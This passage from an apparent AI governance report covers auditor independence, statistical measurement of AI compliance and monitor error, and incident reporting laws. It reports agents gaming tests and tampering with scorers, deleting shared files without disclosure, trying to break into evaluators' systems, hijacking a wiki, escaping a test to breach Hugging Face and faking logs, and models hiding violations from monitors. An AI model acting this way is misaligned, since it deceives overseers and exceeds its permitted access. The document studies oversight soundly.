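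For these reasons, the result applies better to purchasing agents than to the companies with the most advanced models. Thousands of businesses will use similar agents, and a board can set numerical criteria for these agents, much as Gujarat did for factories.

### Private auditors and the Illinois law

If a company chooses its own auditor, the state needs few staff and the work can start quickly. Illinois takes this approach in its law SB 315, which requires every large developer of advanced models to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. California and New York have no such requirement.

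The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and that the company must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days. Detailed rules also govern auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

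Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Crowell & Moring writes that auditors will examine the models' risks and the measures against them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to compliance with the law's requirements for a safety framework, which each company writes for itself. If auditors checked only this compliance, a company could pass by following a weak framework.

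The ban on financial interests stops an auditor from owning shares in the company, but it can hardly cover the audit fee. The developer still hires the auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat's old system. Brundage and colleagues note that accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. With so few large AI developers, many specialist auditors would get more than that from a single client. Illinois could reduce this risk without changing who pays, by having a public body repeat some of each auditor's tests.

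### Licensed verification organisations

A state can also license private organisations to verify AI systems and withdraw the licence from those that do poor work. Companies would choose among the licensed organisations. Connecticut plans a pilot from 2027 to 2030. Brundage and colleagues favour a similar arrangement for auditors, in which a non-profit "auditor of auditors" could revoke their accreditation. They model it on the body that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since the Enron scandal.

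The main attraction of licensing is that specialists do the technical work while the state only has to supervise them. But if companies can choose which licensed organisation audits them, one with a reputation for strictness may lose business to a more lenient one.

Gujarat's old system shows how this can happen, because its auditors were licensed. They needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor could lose the licence for a false report. These were sensible rules, but the regulator rarely looked closely at the reports, and the plants still chose and paid the auditors. A licensing scheme for AI auditors would need regular back-checks from the start, and preferably random assignment too.

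### Board inspectors and appointed experts

Inspectors employed by the board have no client to please, and they can use its legal powers if a company refuses access. But such inspectors are hard to recruit, because public agencies can rarely match the salaries of AI companies.

More inspections are not enough on their own. In a separate part of the Gujarat experiment, retired staff of the regulator raised inspections from about two to four a year per plant. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) reports preliminary results. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues suggest this was because several steps still separated an inspection from any penalty.

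A board that lacks a particular skill can appoint outside experts. Articles 3 and 4 of the European Commission's regulation on model evaluations show how this might work. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider. It must also consider earlier appointments, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous twelve months. The expert has to declare any interests and stay independent throughout the work.

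The Commission can recruit experts through an open call, keep a standing list, run a procurement procedure, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. A company can object to an expert's appointment, but the objection succeeds only if the company proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert falls short of the legal criteria. A company therefore cannot easily remove an expert merely for being critical.

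The regulation requires the Commission to weigh past contracts but does not forbid them. The Commission could make its choices easier to trust by publishing the declarations of interest.

### The FAA and Boeing

If a regulator has too few inspectors, it may let the company's own staff do some of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long done this with aircraft manufacturers. Selected Boeing employees represented the FAA's interests when they certified parts of a new aircraft.

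This delegation grew until Boeing was certifying 96% of the parts for its 737 MAX, according to figures that Brundage and colleagues cite. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA perceived "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers who wanted to keep to the schedule often overruled technical experts. In 2020, Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protections for whistleblowers.

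These figures do not prove that government inspectors would have found the fault, and commercial flying became extremely safe during decades in which the FAA delegated some of its work. But the survey answers fit the pattern from Gujarat, where auditors reported more honestly once the plants no longer controlled their pay. An AI board will be tempted to delegate, as the FAA was, because a developer's engineers understand its models better than anyone outside. The board can use the engineers' knowledge as long as it does not let them sign the finding.

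### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, with access like an employee's, but belongs to an outside organisation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such evaluators in September 2026. Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman also committed his company to the arrangement.

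In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

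Continuing access suits systems that change often. An embedded evaluator can test a new model before customers or staff depend on it, while a yearly auditor may hear of it months later. Embedded evaluators can also learn how people in the company really make decisions, which documents may not show.

The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. A bank examiner works for a public authority with legal powers, and the bank cannot send the examiner away, whereas METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. An evaluator who wants to keep that access has a reason to avoid conflict with the company, even if the company applies no pressure. Evaluators who share an office with the company's staff for a year may also become friends with them or start to think about a job there.

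A company could use even narrow redactions to hide an embarrassing result. In an earlier project, METR partly addressed this problem by reading the full version of one of Anthropic's risk documents and commenting publicly on whether the redactions were justified. Publication delays also need a limit, because a warning about a model loses much of its value if it appears after the model's release. A fixed maximum, such as 30 days, would leave time to repair a security hole.

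Embedded evaluators may find it harder to work for a public authority later. The European Commission would have to consider METR's recent agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI before asking it to evaluate a model. METR is also small, with an estimated 21 to 50 staff in early 2026, so placing six people in one company uses a substantial share of its capacity.

A legislature could keep the advantages of embedding evaluators in a company while making them much less dependent on it. It could give them a legal right of access, pay them from a levy on the industry, and have them send their full reports to the board. The company could still ask for redactions and delays, but the board would decide.

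## Measuring compliance

Compliance measurement involves converting test results into a rate and estimating its uncertainty. The auditors of the dental clinics' purchasing agent found that it obeyed hidden instructions in 17 of 296 test orders, a rate of 5.7%. With so few orders, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.6% to 9%. The limit was 1%, so the agent fails even at the low end of that range.

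A board can measure whether a company has the required documents and procedures, how often its system breaks a criterion in tests, and how often it does so in real use. Good results on one measure are weak evidence of good results on the others. The software firm behind the purchasing agent might have an excellent policy on hidden instructions and a 6% failure rate in tests, but not know how many real orders went wrong.

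### Documents and procedures

Documents are the easiest thing to measure, because companies publish many of them and assessing them doesn't require access to a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks, which are their policies for identifying and managing catastrophic risks from their models. Each company received between 0% and 100% on each of 65 criteria, which were adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and weighted by importance. One criterion is whether the company defines the maximum risk it will accept. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

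Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria describe an ideal that older industries took decades to approach. But the median company could have tripled its score to 54% by adopting the best provision any of the companies already had on each criterion.

A high score shows that a company has made good promises, but not that it keeps them. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the usual document describing its test results, although its framework committed it to sharing them. A company can also earn points for setting a danger threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, while a company with strict internal practices gets no credit for them if it never wrote them down. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped the Emirati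 company G42 write its framework, which came third. They disclose this and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether the scoring was too generous.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure whether 16 companies had kept eight voluntary commitments, which most of them signed in 2023. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

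A zero meant that the researchers had found no public evidence of compliance, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but only eight of the sixteen made models that produce either. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 76% of them, largely because the commitments were vague (one was simply to protect children).

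The Future of Life Institute ran into the same difficulty in late 2025 when it looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents. It recorded "No information found" for five leading American developers. OpenAI had told the institute that it had formal incident response plans, but such plans do not necessarily include telling the authorities. A board that can demand documents could find out which companies have no reporting procedure and which have one but keep it private.

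### Behaviour in tests

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures agents' behavior. One of its 17 benchmarks gives agents ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which they cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

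*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark of 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. A model's score is its average cheating rate across the scenarios. Scores for the 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Chance can hardly explain a gap that large, but it could explain some of the smaller ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an uncertainty interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, so it is hard to be sure that Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less.

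The average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, as does a model that cheats in one out of 25 runs in every scenario. A customer whose work resembles the bad scenario should avoid the first model. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps distinguish such models.

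Test results also depend heavily on how carefully someone looks for violations. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study in which the security firm Dreadnode gave 22 models hacking exercises from a popular benchmark. In earlier audits of the same benchmark, the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Dreadnode audited each of its 1,518 runs individually and found that, under the normal instructions, 37.1% of the successes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. The models appeared to solve 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% honestly.

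These three percentages are not directly comparable, because the audits covered different models and NIST also counted failed runs. NIST had warned that its figures included only the cases its current tool detected, and that the tool might have missed some. Still, an official who had seen only the earlier audits would probably have thought cheating was a marginal problem.

Careful checking still leaves out untested situations, and it does not help when an agent recognises the test.

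### Behaviour in real use

The people an agent might harm care most about what it does in real use, but outsiders have few ways to measure this. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) comes closest, with an analysis of 20,574 real sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. It counts a failure only if the developer visibly corrects the agent or objects, so it misses mistakes that the developer fixes without comment or never notices. The analysis also leaves out anything the agent did on its own initiative, because there was no instruction to compare it with. That rule makes sense for studying how well agents follow instructions, but a board would be especially interested in what they do without instructions.

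Public complaints can reveal some of these cases. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. It rates 121 of them (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI classifier sorted them.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows how many runs the reports came from. 3,607 incidents would be alarming in 100,000 runs, but a remarkably good record in ten billion if users had reported most of the failures, which they surely had not. A rise in complaints may also just mean that more people use agents. The collection is useful for identifying what can go wrong, but not for measuring how often failures occur.

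AI companies could measure compliance much better, because they can log every run. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own internal traffic in several layers and audits the results. A board could use such data to calculate a real violation rate if it could check the company's counts.

### What a clean record can prove

If inspectors test an agent in *n* independent runs and see no violations, they can be 95% confident that its true violation rate is below about 3/*n*, but they cannot conclude that it never commits violations. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". If the true violation rate is *p*, the probability that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

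After 3,000 clean runs, for example, inspectors can state that the violation rate is below 0.1%. For a purchasing agent that handles 50 orders a week, this means at most about one violation every 20 weeks, which the clinics may find acceptable. But a popular agent might complete a million runs a day, and the same rate would allow up to 1,000 violations a day. To claim fewer than one a day, the inspectors would need three million clean runs.

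The rule also assumes that the runs are independent, and runs of the same scenario rarely are. If an agent spots a forged quote once, it will probably spot the same quote again. When *N* runs are divided into scenarios of *m* runs each, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, they carry about as much information as

*N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent runs. Take 25 scenarios of 40 runs each, with a correlation of 0.5. The thousand runs are then worth 1,000/20.5, or about 49. If they are all clean, the inspectors can support a claim of "below about 6%", rather than the 0.3% that a thousand independent runs would allow.

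More runs of the same scenarios would barely help. At this correlation, 25 scenarios can never provide more information than 50 independent runs, however many times the inspectors repeat each one. Spreading the original thousand runs over 200 scenarios, with five runs each, would provide about as much information as 333 independent runs. A board with a limited budget should therefore usually add scenarios before adding repeats.

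*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classified 12.58% of 2,583 emails between AI agents as misaligned, with a 95% interval from 8.88% to 16.61%. That interval is about three times as wide as it would be if the emails were independent, presumably because emails from the same agent resemble each other. The sample therefore gives only about as much precision as 280 independent emails would.

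### What a monitor misses

Nobody can read a million logs a day, so companies and researchers use AI monitors to search the logs for violations. If a monitor catches only a quarter of the violations, an observed rate of 0.5% means a true rate of about 2%.

False alarms have the opposite effect. Let *q* be the share of runs the monitor flags, *s* the share of violations it catches, and *f* the share of innocent runs it flags by mistake. The true rate is then

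*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

With no false alarms, this gives the 2% above. But if the monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of innocent runs, the true rate is about 0.4%, and most of the flagged runs were innocent. A company that publishes "0.5%" without these two error rates could have either true rate.

Inspectors can estimate what share of violations a monitor catches by planting known violations in the logs. If it finds 25 out of 100, it probably catches between 17% and 35% of violations like these. If it also flags 0.5% of real runs, with no false alarms, then probably between 1.4% and 2.9% of runs contain violations. Planted violations may be easier to find than real ones, because inspectors can only plant the kinds they think of, so they should also read a random sample of the runs that the monitor passed. If 2% of all runs contain violations and the monitor catches a quarter of them, a thousand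 passed runs would contain about 15 missed violations.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took the first approach when it measured how often models cheat in its hacking tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, staff tested the monitor on cheating they had already found by hand, and the institute presents its results as lower bounds. Every model tested sometimes attempted to cheat. When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either.

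Several monitors can catch more than one does, but they may all miss the same cases. In the study of agents' emails, at least one of three AI judges flagged 16.57% of the emails, more than any judge flagged alone. But all three flagged too few compared with a human's labels on a small sample.

### Rare and grave failures

A single violation rate counts all violations equally. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) illustrates this with two coding agents that fail, one by making a small syntax error and the other by deleting an entire branch of a project. A measure of task completion alone would give both the same score. It can also miss violations in successful tasks. The paper cites an analysis of web agents in which nearly 40% of successful tasks involved breaking a safety policy.

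AISI staff accidentally set up one hacking test so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt failed because the systems were secure. This run counts the same in a simple cheating rate as one in which a model looked up the answer online.

The obvious remedy is to give serious violations more weight, but the choice of weight can change which system scores better. Suppose two versions of the purchasing agent each handle 10,000 orders. The old version breaks a criterion 100 times, always by ordering a few too many gloves. The new version does so only ten times, but one of those violations is emailing the clinics' bank login to a fake supplier. By simple count, the new version is ten times better. If the leaked login counts as much as 1,000 glove mistakes, the new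 version scores 1,009 against the old version's 100, making it about ten times worse. If the leak counts as much as 50, the new version scores 59 and is better again.

The ranking thus depends on a number that someone had to choose. The weighted score is also very unstable, because it depends almost entirely on one leak. One leak in 10,000 orders is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 400,000.

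It would be clearer to publish a separate failure rate for each level of severity and set a separate limit for the most serious failures. A version of the agent that leaks a bank login would then fail no matter how well it orders gloves. For serious failures too rare to show up in tests, the board also needs to check the safeguards directly, for example by testing whether the agent can read the bank login.

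### When a metric becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Companies that know how a board will score them have an incentive to improve their scores, and making their systems safer is not always the cheapest way to do that.

A company can improve its results by training its model on the test questions or very similar ones, or by changing what it counts. An agent that sends ten emails for each order will appear to fail a tenth as often if the company counts emails instead of orders. Safety frameworks are even easier to improve on paper, and Stelling and colleagues accept that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputations.

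A company can also avoid breaching a limit by changing or removing it. An early draft of xAI's framework set specific limits on what its models could do. The final version, in August 2025, left them out. By then, Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's limits on hacking tests. xAI may have had a good reason for the change.

A score can also mislead when nobody intends to game it. When Dreadnode told its models not to cheat and threatened them with automatic failure, a measure of their tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But the remaining cheating shifted from searching the internet towards probing the test's infrastructure, and four models cheated more under some of the new instructions. A monitor that looked only for internet searches would have exaggerated the improvement. Similarly, a model trained to satisfy a monitor may learn to hide violations instead of avoiding them.

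### The case for public scores, and against

Public scores give buyers better information than advertising does. A clinic that wants a purchasing agent cannot run thousands of tests itself, and most existing safety data comes from the developers. Scores also put pressure on companies that care about their reputations, and show which improvements are realistic. If one company already publishes detailed danger thresholds, its competitors can hardly claim that doing so is impossible. Wang and colleagues cite interviews indicating that an older index, which scores technology companies on users' rights, strengthened social movements by giving them clear and newsworthy information.

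The main argument against public scores is that they look more exact than they are. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks by combining the questions of each with the scoring methods of the others. The scoring method affected the results more than the questions did. Rankings in the middle of the table were unstable, so a company could rise or fall several places without changing its model.

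Scores can also conflict because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the tracker AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues scored only the written frameworks, where Meta's commitments were more explicit, and AI Lab Watch considered a wider range of safety practices. Similarly, Google's newest models were behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's best on Gray Swan's cheating test but among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions. A newspaper that reports only one of these rankings can easily mislead its readers.

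The scorer may have conflicts of interest too. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

These are good reasons to change how scores are published, but they do little to justify secrecy. Buyers will compare products anyway, and without the scores they would have only the developers' claims. A board could group models into a few broad bands instead of ranking them, and publish the uncertainty and the results for each type of task beside the overall figure. On Gray Swan's test, models at 0.8% and 62.8% would be in different bands, while models at 4.1% and 8.0% might share one.

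### What a board must be able to demand

A board needs usage totals, because a count of violations means little without the number of runs. The totals should show how many runs each version of an agent completed, and with which tools and permissions. The board itself should define a run, so that a company cannot lower its violation rate by counting runs differently. The board can then check the totals against the company's billing records, which the company has other reasons to keep accurate.

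The board should demand each monitor's error rates and the evidence behind them. It should also be able to plant violations without warning the staff who run the monitor, because a company that knew about the check could watch its logs unusually closely that week. The planted cases must use simulated money and data, and a few people at the company need to know about them in case someone mistakes one for a real emergency.

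Hidden test sets make it harder to train a model to pass the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. But each test run on a company's computers may expose the items, so a board should replace some of them regularly and keep others in reserve. If a model does much better on old items than on new ones of the same difficulty, it has probably learned the old ones. Companies can reasonably object to failing a secret test, so the board should publish the criteria and some retired items, and let companies examine their failures under confidentiality.

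Finally, the board needs notice of every update to a model or to an agent's instructions, tools or permissions. Retesting everything would often be too expensive. Inspectors would need about 2,300 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a violation rate had doubled from 1% to 2%. If they are notified promptly, they can repeat only the affected tests and monitor the new version more closely in real use for the first few weeks.

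Companies should also give notice when they change their safety frameworks. In February 2026, within three months of the study by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic replaced the version they had scored. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to such frameworks, offers a way to track changes. It breaks each framework into individual commitments and records, for example, when a company must test a model, who else takes part and what the company must do if the result is bad. If a company had to submit a marked-up copy with reasons for each change, a board could see at once where a commitment had been weakened, for example from "we will" to "we may".

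## What counts as an incident and who must report it

Some failures are too rare to show up in any test, so a board will hear of them only after they happen in real use. The board usually relies on companies to report them, and companies are required to report only what the law counts as an incident.

### Hazard, near miss and harm event

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a fault in an agent's software. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that did. Luck often determines whether a fault remains only a hazard or leads to a near miss or a harm event.

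Suppose a care home uses an AI agent to keep its residents' medication lists up to date. When the same drug appears twice on a list, the agent deletes the older entry. This is usually right, but not for someone who takes one strength in the morning and another at night. As long as no resident takes a drug this way, the fault is only a hazard.

Then a man with epilepsy moves in, and the agent deletes his evening dose. The nurse on duty remembers giving him a tablet the night before and restores the entry, so this is a near miss. If she had been on holiday, a temporary nurse would have followed the list, and the man might have had a seizure and broken his hip. The same deletion would then have been a harm event.

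Near misses are far more common than harm events. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm, and an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as frequent as harm events. A regulator that receives reports only of harm events therefore misses most of the chances to find a fault before it hurts someone.

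The reporting threshold also limits a board's other powers, because a board cannot request the logs of an event it does not know about. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, some of them messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the EU's AI Office. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm, so EU rules set no obvious reporting deadline. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report, but would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, however, states that the company did not report the case.

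There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the main definitions and found that public databases tend to include events that nearly caused harm, while most definitions written for policy require actual harm. They also list several unsolved problems, such as where a near miss begins and whether the same failure in a thousand copies of an agent is one incident or a thousand.

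### Four reporting duties

The main laws on reporting AI incidents differ in what they cover and how quickly a company must act.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Does it cover internal testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | A "critical safety incident", which usually means injury, death or catastrophic damage | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority that can respond to an imminent danger | Yes, except for deception in a test designed to provoke it |
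| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The same as in California |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (main duties postponed) | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | National market surveillance authorities | Only tests in real-world conditions |
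| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (in force) | A "serious incident", as above | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Disputed for unreleased models |

For general-purpose models, the EU's code of practice adds specific deadlines, including five days for cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has signed the code.

California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The third is death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially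 higher catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

The care home case would probably not have to be reported in California even if the man broke his hip, because nobody had stolen a model or lost control of one. California also places the duty to report on the developer of the underlying model, which might never hear about the accident. In the EU, a broken hip could count as serious harm to health. The firm that sells the agent would then have to report it within 15 days, but only if the agent is high-risk and the postponed duties have taken effect. If the nurse catches the mistake, none of these laws requires a report.

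### The Hugging Face breach under both systems

In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. An OECD monitor that uses AI to help sort news reports labelled the breach an incident because it had compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. It is less clear whether the breach counts as an incident under the law and who would have to report it.

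Since the breach injured nobody and caused limited damage, only California's category for deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its three conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents arguably deceived OpenAI, although public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide their actions. The exception for tests arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke a real attack on another company. The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk, because it is difficult to connect a theft of test answers to mass death.

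On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This considerably strengthens the case for deception but does little to prove a catastrophic risk. Evidence that bore directly on the duty to report appeared only after an investigation that OpenAI had chosen to allow. Arnold and Llerena object to this order of events, arguing that a company should not need all the information about an incident before it has to report, because the report is supposed to produce that information.

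California law had not required a report of the breach, but the state considered it serious enough to include in its November lawsuit against OpenAI, described in CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that the AI Act's testing exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting duty. Bastians and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

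The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, and this favours a duty to report. But OpenAI attributed the breach mainly to the other model, which it had never released. If that model had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would be much weaker, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same attack.

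According to KQED, Hugging Face also noticed the intrusion first and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. A reporting duty that falls only on developers works badly when the developer learns of an incident later than others do. California's law sensibly also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents.

### What other industries have learned

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare. They describe each reporting system by seven features: its goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident it covers, how close the event came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report.

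The goal of an incident reporting system affects most of the other choices in its design. Few systems are good at both helping an industry learn from mistakes and holding companies responsible for them. An engineer who expects a report to lead to a fine will probably write less, or nothing. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a country may need several systems, each with a single goal.

The best-known reporting system for learning is American aviation's confidential one, which began in 1975. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the reporters' identities before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish the people who sent them. The system has received more than two million reports and revealed hazards that no other source had.

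The rail industry tried to copy this system and largely failed, which is a reason for caution about copying it for AI. The rail version also promises confidentiality and sends reports to NASA, but confidentiality alone was evidently not enough. Only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective.

AI probably resembles rail more than aviation in this respect. Wei and Heim note that AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes also depend on trade unions, which hardly exist in AI companies. The leading developers have already agreed to share information about serious threats and flaws, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear exactly how they use this agreement.

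The evidence for mandatory reporting is fairly good. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints about identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because companies took more care.

Careless drafting can undo some of this benefit. Some of these laws exempted stolen data if the company had encrypted it, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13%. An AI law that exempted "testing" without defining it could lead to similar behaviour.

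A board will probably need both mandatory and voluntary reporting, as Dixon and Frase (2024) proposed in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Companies should have to report harm and loss of control, since they have the most to gain from keeping quiet. Employees, customers and outside researchers should have a voluntary channel, because they may see things the company has missed or hidden. People are more likely to use it if a separate body runs it and removes their names before passing reports to the board.

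Human reports remain necessary even with automated monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38% of the incidents. But in a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a public authority. The care home's nurse would probably call the firm that sold the agent, so the firm should be required to pass serious complaints on to the regulator.

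### Seven changes to the reporting laws

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara from September 2026, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers in the United States and the EU:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
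4. Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to the company behind it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

Covering near misses and internal use would make the biggest difference to which incidents a board hears about. Together, these changes would make the Hugging Face breach reportable without any argument about catastrophic risk or a model's release date. They would probably also cover the German wiki case, if the law counted an agent acting outside its authorised limits as a near miss.

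Tracing an attack to the company responsible matters because the victim may not know whom to contact. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but the public learned only five days later that OpenAI was responsible. If OpenAI had not recognised its own agents, tracing the attack might have taken much longer.

Sharing lessons will require changes in California, where the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), the reports go to the legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary in 2027. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report may describe a security hole that other companies have not yet closed. But those companies need to know about the hole to close it, so a board should be able to warn them privately straight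 away and publish the details later.

Wei and Heim found that near-miss reporting systems are usually voluntary, and that researchers agree reports should not lead to punishment. A legal duty to report near misses is still defensible for the largest AI developers, because they are few, they already log what their agents do, and the rail industry's experience suggests that many would not volunteer reports. A voluntary channel is enough for a care home.

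OpenAI now supports stricter rules. In August 2026, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026). In September, it announced its own framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that the law should cover such events.

### Safe harbours and negligence

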